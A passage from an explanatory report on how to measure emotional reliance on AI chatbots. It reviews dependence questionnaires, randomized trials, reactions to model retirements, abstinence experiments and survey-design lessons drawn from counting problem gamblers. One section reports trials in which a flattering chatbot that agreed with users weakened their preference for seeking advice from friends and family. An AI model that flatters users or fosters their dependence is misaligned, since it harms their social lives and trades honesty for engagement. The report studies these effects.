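| Relying too much on them | 4 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Being emotionally dependent on them | 5 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Finding it difficult to control use | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Having tried and failed to cut down | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
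| Having damaged relationships through use | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |

Statements about losing sleep and losing interest in other activities also didn't distinguish people who called themselves dependent from those who didn't. The first group typically used chatbots several times a day, while the second used them several times a week, but their sessions were about the same length.

Even among participants who called themselves dependent, at least half disagreed that they relied too much on chatbots, and overall scores on every dependence scale were on the "disagree" side. Milton and colleagues conclude that current scales don't match how young adults experience dependence. Their participants talked mostly about convenience and letting chatbots think for them. One had relied on AI to pass a maths class, and another was a programmer whose coding skills were fading. Only five of the 74 used chatbots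 for reasons related to companionship.

The mismatch is therefore better evidence about how people understood the word "dependent" than about whether the scales can detect emotional reliance. The questionnaire encouraged a broad reading by noting that people can be dependent on glasses. Some participants did describe something closer to Nadia's situation. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious. But if the group contained only a few people like this, their answers would hardly affect its median. Similarly, if ten of the 74 had damaged a relationship and the other 64 strongly disagreed that they had, the median answer would still be 1.

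### Enthusiasm, habit or illness?

Critics of these scales argue that statements borrowed from addiction research can make ordinary use look like an illness. For example, most people who wear glasses would feel uneasy without them, need to have them available and fail if they tried to use them less, but nobody would call these people addicts.

Some evidence suggests that AI dependence questionnaires may measure something other than emotional dependence. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found that those with higher dependence scores were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, the opposite of what we would expect if the scale simply measured harmful use. One explanation it offers is that the scale picks up students who are more engaged in their work. *A scoping review on the mental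 health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found that most studies of emotional dependence used addiction frameworks even though they were examining attachment.

In the strict sense used in classic attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Nadia clearly seeks comfort from her chatbot and suffers during an outage, but it may not make her more confident elsewhere.

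A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applied strict definitions of attachment and addiction to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. It found that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that none of the studies proved true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes the review's limits. The original search records had not survived, so the team had to go back and verify the sources. The 12 studies are not a complete set and include two preprints, and the search ended in 2025.

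The review is good evidence that researchers have used clinical words loosely. It is much weaker evidence that addiction to chatbots doesn't exist, because studies that never tested for loss of control or all four parts of attachment were unlikely to find them. The review is also compatible with people being emotionally attached to chatbots in the everyday sense of feeling a bond.

Other researchers are more willing to speak of addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that intensive chatbot use can fit a behavioural-addiction framework and may interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Shen (2026) agrees that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed. Shen's team compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of addiction. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to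 your AI chatbot?* reports that chatbot use was affecting some people's daily lives. Like case reports, the posts show that such problems occur but not how common they are.

A high score alone doesn't establish an illness, as the critics say, but Nadia's missed shifts would be harmful whether or not psychiatrists ever recognised a disorder. Researchers can count people in her position without settling the dispute, as long as they ask about need, loss of control and damage separately, because a single total doesn't distinguish them. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* also proposes distinguishing between needing AI in general and needing one particular AI companion. A person who could switch to an equally capable assistant without distress would have only the first kind of need. The editorial presents this distinction as something to test, and adds that a bond can also support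 a person's life.

### What would make a score trustworthy

The most direct test would compare questionnaire scores with clinicians' judgements from interviews. When a condition is rare, a questionnaire, like the companies' classifiers, can flag more people who don't have it than people who do. Researchers therefore need the interviews to measure the questionnaire's error rates and choose a cutoff score. Yan lists no such comparison for any of the ten scales.

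*Development and validation of screening tool for excessive and problematic use* partly tested a questionnaire on excessive use of digital devices by comparing each possible cutoff with a separate measure of disordered behaviour. The results for gambling looked perfect, but only three of about 112 participants met the criterion. The separate measure was also a questionnaire, so a person who misjudged their own habits could have made the same mistake on both.

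A second test is whether high scores predict later trouble, such as missed work or lost friendships. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* related scores on an eight-item AI dependence scale to work engagement a year later. Low engagement is milder than the damage that defines harmful dependence. An earlier study of the AI Dependence Scale found that mental health problems predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. On that evidence, a high score may be a better sign of existing distress than of future harm.

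Scores should also be fairly stable over a few weeks if nothing in a person's life has changed. Yan reports evidence of stability for three of the ten scales: the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, the AI Attachment Scale and the Generative AI Dependency Scale. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, early scores for emotional dependence also strongly predicted scores at the end. Stability rules out some random answering, but a scale that measures enthusiasm instead of dependence could also produce stable scores.

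Finally, a score should mean the same thing in different countries. Researchers test this by checking whether people with the same level of dependence answer alike in each language and culture. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale kept its 11-item structure in a Turkish version tested on 391 adults. That is a first step, but Turkish and Taiwanese users with the same level of dependence could still differ in how readily they admit to losing control. Yan lists comparability across groups as a gap for all ten scales, including Waseda's. Until researchers fill that gap, a higher average in one country could reflect more dependence, a different reading of the statements or a greater willingness to agree with them.

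## Does chatbot use create reliance, and does losing access reveal it?

If people form a reliance on chatbots, using one made them need it when they hadn't before. A survey can't test this causal claim. If people who talk to a chatbot every night are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were lonely. A bereavement or a run of night shifts could also have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

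*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely than people who didn't, but that among these users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. AI may relieve loneliness until people come to depend on it, or sociable older people may be quicker to try new software and the loneliest users may rely on it most.

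Researchers can get better evidence by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, so that the groups start out alike, or by observing what happens when people lose a chatbot they already use. In experiments so far, a chatbot's manner and the topics people discuss with it have had small effects on attachment. No experiment has shown how often chatbot use creates emotional reliance.

### The OpenAI–MIT trial

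In a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (anything the person liked, a set personal question or a set non-personal one).

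The table shows how participants' final scores differed, after adjusting for their earlier scores. A minus sign means less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
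| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are small. If the coefficients are in points on the five-point dependence scale, the largest is about 0.15 standard deviations.

The link between heavy use and dependence in the last row may not be causal, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from one minute to nearly 28. Someone growing attached to ChatGPT would probably talk longer, and so would someone having a lonely month. People who had used companion apps before the trial also ended it with higher dependence scores, so some of the differences may have been there from the start. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to tell one group to talk for five minutes a day and another for thirty.

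Fang and colleagues' method could make voice look better than it is. They compared voice users with text users who had spent the same amount of time, but voice itself made people talk longer (about six minutes a day with the expressive voice, against just over four by text). Matching people on time therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, summarise the result more bluntly, saying that voice mode made no difference.

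Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Three OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues had criticised the study for its small size and loose design. The criticism of the design is fair for the link between time and dependence, and a larger sample wouldn't have fixed that problem.

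### Heavy users outside the trial

A parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. It defined "power users" as people who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on any one day. The researchers linked 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from power users, to the respondents' usage records.

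Power users' conversations contained more signs of emotion, but their survey answers differed only slightly from other users'. They were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and a little more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group thought of it as a friend. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started on phones, so the answers don't represent voice users or ChatGPT users as a whole.

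Comparing the two studies shows why random assignment matters. On the platform, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, text conversations were more emotional. Different counting methods may explain part of the reversal, because the platform study flagged a whole conversation if any message showed a sign, while the trial counted messages. But much of it probably reflects who chooses voice and what they use it for, since a programmer pasting in an error message, for example, has little reason to speak aloud.

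### Changing how the chatbot behaves

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people makes them more attached. The researchers used a "steering vector", a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity, to make the open model Llama-3.1-70B warmer and more personal or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five vector strengths and one of two topics, either emotional and personal matters or British politics. Participants talked with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

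Each week, participants rated on a 100-point scale how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with the warm versions scored 6 points higher than people with the cold ones. They also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, at half the maximum strength, and fell when the chatbot became gushing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that level of warmth.

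This is good evidence that design affects attachment, but weaker evidence about reliance, because an average doesn't show how the effect is spread across people. A six-point rise could mean that everyone became six points sadder, or that one person in ten became 60 points sadder and nobody else changed. Only the second would suggest that a few people had come to need the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people assigned to them instead of the cold ones, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The 23% doesn't measure how many participants were dependent, because the pattern only captures the direction of change. A person whose sadness rose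 from 5 to 10 while their enjoyment slipped from 80 to 78 could fit it.

The chatbot's warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

The respondents to the AI Security Institute's survey of British adults were almost certainly participants in this trial, who had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month. Before the trial began, participants reported how often they used AI for company or emotional support, and the yearly, weekly and daily shares exactly match those in the survey. Several of the trial's researchers work at the institute. The sample resembled the census, but people who dislike chatbots had an obvious reason not to join.

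#### Flattery, advice and word games

Flattering chatbots can also change whom people turn to for advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering chatbot that agreed with them, and others with a neutral one. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

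A single conversation with a chatbot seems to have little lasting effect on well-being, even when people follow its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60% of the control group, and well-being did not differ between the groups. The trial provides little evidence about reliance, because people can follow advice without needing the adviser and 20 minutes is too short to build a habit.

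Habits can also form around things that offer no emotional support. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. Without the word-game group, the researchers might have mistaken an ordinary daily habit for something specific to AI.

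The experiments don't measure how many people become reliant. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, similarly concludes that dependency-like use has been documented in some groups, but that studies have not yet measured it as an effect of chatbot use across the population.

### Do people stumble into reliance?

Nadia first turned to ChatGPT for help with an apology. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (June 2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues argued that emotional use commonly begins this way. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset, and gets a kind reply. They say a good experience like this then makes people more likely to turn to AI for support and less likely to turn to other people.

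The evidence cited for the first step, from tasks like drafting emails to having a companion, is *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom hadn't set out to find one. The study shows that people do take this route, but not how often, because everyone who writes there about their companion already has one. To measure that, researchers would need to follow people from the first emails they draft with a chatbot, including those who never go further.

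For the second step, Shi and colleagues use the OpenAI–MIT trial, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Open-ended | +9.5% | −5.4% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so personal conversations probably changed people's preferences. But the researchers told the personal group to discuss personal matters, so those participants didn't start doing so by accident. The non-personal group's conversations were closest to routine tasks, and its preferences hardly changed, which suggests that routine use alone isn't enough to change them.

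The open-ended group's results fit the by-product account better. Nobody told these people to discuss personal subjects, yet their preference for AI rose almost as much. Researchers could next check whether the increase came mainly from people whose conversations had drifted towards personal subjects.

Even then, preferring AI wouldn't mean relying on it. The personal group's preferences shifted the most, but after adjusting for time spent, its members scored lower for emotional dependence than the open-ended group. People may find a chatbot a good listener without coming to need it.

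Some evidence also suggests that emotional use persists once it has begun. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier companionship use. This could be because habit led to emotional use, or because some people were lonely all year.

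About a quarter of the 439 participants (108) had stopped using Character.AI. The true share may well be higher, because people who lose interest in an app may also lose interest in a survey about it. Some people do come to rely emotionally on a chatbot they started using for other purposes, such as ChatGPT for work, but nobody knows how common this is. This study can't show it, because its participants had already chosen a companion app.

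### When a company takes the chatbot away

Emotional reliance involves distress or difficulty when the chatbot is unavailable, so taking the chatbot away should reveal who is reliant. Researchers can rarely take a chatbot away from people who are attached to it, but companies have done so several times.

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to children. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back as an option within days after protests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

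Even if that 0.1% applied to all of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it would be about 900,000 people. Some of them surely liked GPT-4o only for its prose. But the number of people attached to the model could also be higher, because only paying users had been able to choose it since August. No one knows how many Replika users lost a romantic partner. The app had tens of millions of registered accounts, but many of their owners would have left long before the change or never used the feature.

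#### Protest and distress

Suppose that GPT-4o disappears overnight. A copywriter who spent months perfecting prompts for it posts ten angry messages. A subscriber complains that they paid for a choice of models. Nadia, whose companion no longer sounds familiar, can't sleep but posts nothing. A count of complaints would include the first two, whose objections are practical, and miss Nadia, who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

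*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These groups overlap, and more than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories. Posts with the hashtag didn't always describe distress (one said "We paid for model choices"), and those that did, such as "I can't stop crying", could have been exaggerated for an audience.

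The posts came from 381 accounts, which averaged about four posts each. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so we can't estimate from the protest what share of them was upset. People who complain in public also aren't representative of everyone affected. They are more likely to be confident, angry or used to posting, and someone who is ashamed of needing a chatbot has good reason to stay quiet.

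Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard analysed a larger set of 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after the 2023 and 2025 changes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

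These are percentages of posts, and an update changes who posts. Suppose a community normally has 100 posts, 20 of them negative. If its regulars post as before and newcomers add 19 complaints, 39 of the 119 posts are negative, or 33%. That would account for the whole rise for ChatGPT even if no regular felt worse. The grief in individual posts may still be real, but the size of the rise doesn't show how many people felt it.

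*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose on Reddit as the disruptions began, and several kinds of distress rose more when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship. This makes it unlikely that the GPT-4o case was unique. But the study included changes short of a complete loss of the companion only if a negative reaction had been documented, so it can't show how often such changes cause distress.

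#### What a shutdown can miss

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, people could still talk to GPT-5. Someone who needed a chatbot to get through the evening, but didn't care which one, might hardly have noticed the change, while someone who grieved for GPT-4o might have managed well without it. Reactions to losing one model are therefore better evidence of attachment to that model than of reliance on chatbots in general.

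*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users in five Reddit communities distinguished between their companion and the service that ran it. According to Do and colleagues, when the companion app Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users in one study described the loss as a death, but some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A person who succeeds may show little distress a month later because they still have the companion they rely on.

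Unlike a shutdown, a failed attempt to quit can be evidence of lost control, one of the signs of harmful dependence. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a user who had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still couldn't stop. People who post about failing to quit are again a self-selected group, since those who quit easily have little to write about.

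### Paying people to stop

A planned abstinence experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers decide who loses access and question every participant, including people who would never post about it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

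People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. But of the two-week group's responses about social life, 42% described little or no change and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

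The result supports the idea that ordinary chatbot use can displace human contact. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used AI for longer each day did not, so the result doesn't suggest that the heaviest users are harmed most. The size of the effect is uncertain because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

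On average, stopping had no significant effect on emotional state, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding people who needed the chatbot. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. Nadia, who lay awake after one outage, might well have refused the offer.

The average would also barely change if only a few people were reliant. If 6 of the 306 people in the two-week group had worsened by one standard deviation, the group's average would have moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. Even the effect on loneliness, which was five times as large, only just reached statistical significance.

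Other withdrawal studies can't fill the gap. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed 11 South Korean workers through four days without chatbots, but it chose them because they depended on chatbots at work, and it excluded emotional dependence.

An abstinence experiment to test for reliance would recruit people who regularly turn to chatbots for comfort and ask them every day about their sleep, their distress and whether they were coping. It could block one group's usual companion and another group's access to all chatbots, to distinguish attachment to one companion from a need for chatbots in general. It would also have to let people stop early and exclude anyone who might be endangered by losing access, so it would miss some of the most severe cases.

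The estimate would have to account for people who refuse to take part. Suppose that researchers invite 1,000 such people, and 100 refuse because they don't think they could cope. Of the other 900, half lose access for two weeks and half keep it. If 8% of those who lose access become badly distressed, compared with 4% of those who keep it, the loss accounts for about 4 percentage points, or 36 people if all 900 had lost access. The share of all 1,000 who are reliant would then be between 3.6%, if none of the people who refused was reliant, and 13.6%, if all of them were.

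## Which study designs would give a trustworthy estimate?

An abstinence experiment can show how many people struggle without a chatbot, but only among those who already turn to one for comfort. To estimate how common emotional reliance is in a whole country, researchers need a large random sample and a way to check what people say about themselves.

The best single study would be a two-phase survey, in which researchers give a short questionnaire to thousands of randomly chosen people and then interview some of them at length. An independent audit of company logs would be a good second study because its weaknesses are different. But neither would guarantee the right answer. Researchers have been counting problem gamblers and people with gaming disorder for much longer, and their estimates still differ several-fold.

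### Two counts of British gamblers

The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions about the past year, such as how often someone bet more than they could afford to lose. Scores run from 0 to 27, and a score of 8 or more indicates problem gambling. Bennett, Spencer and colleagues' *Gambling behaviour* reports that 0.4% of adults scored that high in the 2023–24 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, a national survey of mental health in England. Clarke's *Half of British adults gambled in last month* (2025) gives a 2023 figure of 2.5% from the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, which the industry's regulator launched that year.

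The surveys asked the same nine questions at about the same time, but one result is six times the other. The mental health survey offered slightly different answer options, but Bennett and colleagues estimate that this lowered its figure by only about 0.06 percentage points. It also covered only England, not all of Great Britain, but that can't explain much of the gap either.

The more important difference is how people answered. Interviewers for the mental health survey visited people at home, and most participants typed their answers to the gambling questions into a laptop. The gambling survey's organisers write to randomly chosen addresses and ask people to reply online or on paper.

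Patrick Sturgis, a survey methodologist at the London School of Economics, reviewed the new survey for the regulator in February 2024. In *Assessment of the Gambling Survey for Great Britain (GSGB)*, he called its development exemplary but warned that it might substantially overstate gambling harm. Gamblers might be more willing than other people to answer a survey about gambling, which would make the new figure too high. Or people might hide gambling problems from an interviewer in the room, which would make the older surveys' figures too low.

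The regulator then paid for experiments to test both explanations. In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) invited 6,745 members of a randomly recruited panel to a survey. They told half that the survey was about betting, lotteries and games, and the other half that it was about health, wellbeing and recreation. They also randomly assigned people to answer online or to a telephone interviewer, and to get an older or a newer list of gambling activities.

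When the invitation mentioned gambling, the share of respondents who had gambled in the past year was 4 percentage points higher. The share who scored 1 or more on the index was 1.8 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Answering online instead of by telephone raised the share scoring 1 or more by 4.4 points. The choice of list made no clear difference.

In the 2023 gambling survey, 14.3% of people scored 1 or more, compared with 4.4% in the mental health survey. Sturgis and colleagues conclude that the invitation and the interviewer together could plausibly account for 5 to 6 points of this 9.9-point gap. They describe the unexplained part as about a third of the gap, but their own figures leave 40% to 50% unexplained. Response rates don't explain the rest, because they were similarly low in both surveys (19% and 26%).

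The experiments are also less informative about problem gambling, because a score of 8 or more was too rare to study in a sample of that size. At that level the surveys differ sixfold, compared with about threefold for scores of 1 or more. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of an interviewer, because one who hears every answer by telephone probably inhibits people more than one who sits nearby while they type. The effect of the invitation may be larger in the real survey, because people are likely to read its letters more closely than panel members read a routine email.

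Nobody yet knows which survey is closer to the truth. The Gambling Commission says in *Implementing the recommendations from Professor Sturgis* that the experiments have given it more confidence in its own figures, but that it is still waiting for the raw data it needs for a full comparison with the health surveys. Each survey's results have, however, been fairly steady over time. The gambling survey's figure for scores of 8 or more was 2.7% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026). In the Health Survey for England, another face-to-face survey, 5% of adults scored 1 or more in both 2012 and 2024, according to its *Adults' health-related behaviours*. Sturgis points out that a survey whose estimates are consistently too high or too low can still measure change well, provided its methods stay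 the same.

A survey of chatbot use would face the same problems. Web surveys over-represent people who are comfortable online, which might distort estimates of chatbot use even more than estimates of gambling. When the gambling survey's designers added a paper questionnaire to their pilot, its estimates fell, and adding one would probably lower estimates of chatbot use too.

Researchers should therefore offer a paper version and let people answer in private. The invitation should not mention emotional dependence on AI, but it can still be honest. Sturgis and colleagues, for example, invited people to a survey on health and lifestyle, and included questions on those subjects so that the invitation wouldn't mislead anyone.

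The researchers could also randomly vary the invitation and the method of answering within the main survey to measure how much each affects the result. Asking respondents about these effects wouldn't work as well. Only 21 of the 1,746 people who answered the gambling questions online thought they would have answered an interviewer differently.

### Stricter samples and definitions

Estimates of gaming disorder differ even more widely. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* cites an analysis of 53 studies whose estimates ranged from 0.16% to 21.76%, with a combined estimate of 3.05%.

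Estimates tend to be lower when the sample is closer to the general population. *Problematic Gaming during COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled 38 studies and found problematic gaming in about 10% of undergraduates and 2% of people in general-population samples. The rate also varied by questionnaire, from 8% with one widely used scale to 2% with another.

Stricter definitions have a similar effect. *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks* applied the definitions in the American psychiatric manual (DSM-5) and the World Health Organization's classification (ICD-11) to the same 2,620 young Swiss men. Ninety-five met the DSM-5 criteria, 63 met the ICD-11 criteria, and only 30 met both. The rate was therefore about 1.1% if a case had to meet both definitions and 4.9% if either was enough.

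Emotional reliance on chatbots has no official definition, so researchers can choose one that gives a striking result. They can guard against this by publishing their definition before they collect any data, and by reporting how the estimate would change under a stricter and a looser definition.

### Screening many people and interviewing some

A two-phase survey starts with a *screen*, a short questionnaire that should identify most people who have the condition, even if it also flags many who don't. Interviewers then talk to everyone who screens positive and to a random sample of the rest.

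Suppose researchers screen 20,000 adults and 1,000 screen positive. Interviewers talk to all 1,000 and find that 80 regularly need a chatbot to cope with their feelings and struggle without it. That is 0.40% of the sample. The interviewers also talk to 500 people chosen at random from the 19,000 who screened negative, and find one more case, perhaps someone who talks to a chatbot about football every night and didn't recognise himself in the screening questions. Each of the 500 represents 38 of the 19,000, so this one case adds 38 people to the estimate.

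| Result of screen | People | Interviewed | Cases found | People each interviewee stands for | Estimated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Negative | 19,000 | 500 | 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,500 | 81 | | 118 (0.59%) |

Using the questionnaire alone would have given an estimate of 5%. Interviewing only the people who screened positive would have given an estimate of 0.40% and missed about a third of the cases.

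The 0.59% is still uncertain, because a third of it comes from one man. If the interviewers had found two cases among the 500 instead of one, the estimate would have been 0.78%. One case in 500 is statistically compatible with 1 to about 210 cases among the 19,000, so the true prevalence could be between 0.4% and about 1.5%, before allowing for other errors.

Researchers can narrow this range by concentrating interviews on people who scored just below the cutoff. If 1,500 of the 19,000 did and researchers interviewed 500 of them, each case they found would add only three cases to the estimate. Researchers would still need to interview some of the people with lower scores, or else assume that none of them is a case.

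The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey uses a design like this for several rarer conditions. Ridout, Keyes and colleagues, in *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey*, explain that it put its first questionnaire to 6,912 people. For autism, the researchers selected everyone who scored 8 or more on a 20-item screen and 16% of those who scored from 4 to 7. People with lower scores could enter the second phase only because of their answers about psychosis or eating disorders. (NHS England withdrew the autism results in May 2026 because of a processing error, so the survey is a better guide to the design than to the number of autistic adults.)

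A gambling survey in the Australian state of Victoria applied the same principle when choosing whom to ask extra questions. According to *Associations Between Heavy Episodic Drinking, Drinking While Gambling, and Risky Gambling*, interviewers asked them of every at-risk gambler but of only 11.5% of the gamblers with no sign of a problem, so each person in that 11.5% represented almost nine people.

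Refusals can undo much of the benefit. The English researchers selected 1,742 people for a second interview, but only 887 took part. Suppose half of the 1,000 people who screened positive for reliance refuse an interview, and the other 500 include 40 cases. If the refusers are just as likely to be cases as the people interviewed, the total for the group is still 80. If they are twice as likely, it is 120, and the estimated prevalence rises from 0.59% to 0.79%. People who use a chatbot to avoid talking to humans may well be among those who refuse.

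An interviewer can ask how often someone turns to the chatbot, what happened the last time it was unavailable, and whether work or friendships have suffered. This should remove most careless answers, because someone who ticked boxes at random will have little to say about chatbots. But the gambling experiments suggest that an interviewer may also lead some people to deny a real problem. To find out how many, researchers could randomly assign some participants to type their answers to the same questions in private.

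### How many people a study needs

For a simple random sample, the number of people needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the expected prevalence, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a true rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, researchers would need

1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 19,000 people

Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, or about 76,000. But fewer than 400 people are enough to measure a rate of 10% to within 3 points, so an ordinary opinion poll can measure emotional use reasonably precisely but not emotional reliance. These numbers are minimums because they assume that researchers classify everyone correctly and that the sample doesn't need heavy weighting.

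A survey of 19,000 people is feasible. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026) collected answers from 20,775 adults in a year. If the response rate were 19%, as in that survey's first year, researchers would need to approach about 100,000 people.

A survey's cost depends mainly on whether it uses face-to-face interviews. Sturgis cites a 2011 estimate from a large American survey of $10 per online response and $192 per face-to-face interview. At those prices, 19,000 online responses would cost about $190,000, and the same number of interviews about $3.6 million. The two-phase survey in the example, with 20,000 online screens and 1,500 interviews, would cost about $490,000. Prices have risen since 2011 and clinicians cost more than ordinary interviewers, but the two-phase design would still be far cheaper than interviewing everyone.

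Adding respondents to a biased survey doesn't remove the bias. The gambling survey has about three times as many participants as the mental health survey, so chance affects its result less, but we can't tell from sample size which result is right.

A national sample can also include too few young people, who report more emotional use of chatbots than most other groups. About 13% of England's population was aged 16 to 24 in 2022, but that group provided only 4.6% of the responses to the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, or about 320 people. If 1% of them relied emotionally on a chatbot, the sample would include about three such people. The gambling survey's minimum age rose from 16 to 18 because so few 16- and 17-year-olds had responded to the pilot. A study of reliance should therefore recruit extra young adults and survey children separately.

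Household surveys also leave out people in prisons, hostels and care homes. Ridout and colleagues expect this to have little effect on national estimates because the group is small, but some of these people are very isolated and could be unusually likely to rely emotionally on chatbots.

### Asking people for their chat logs

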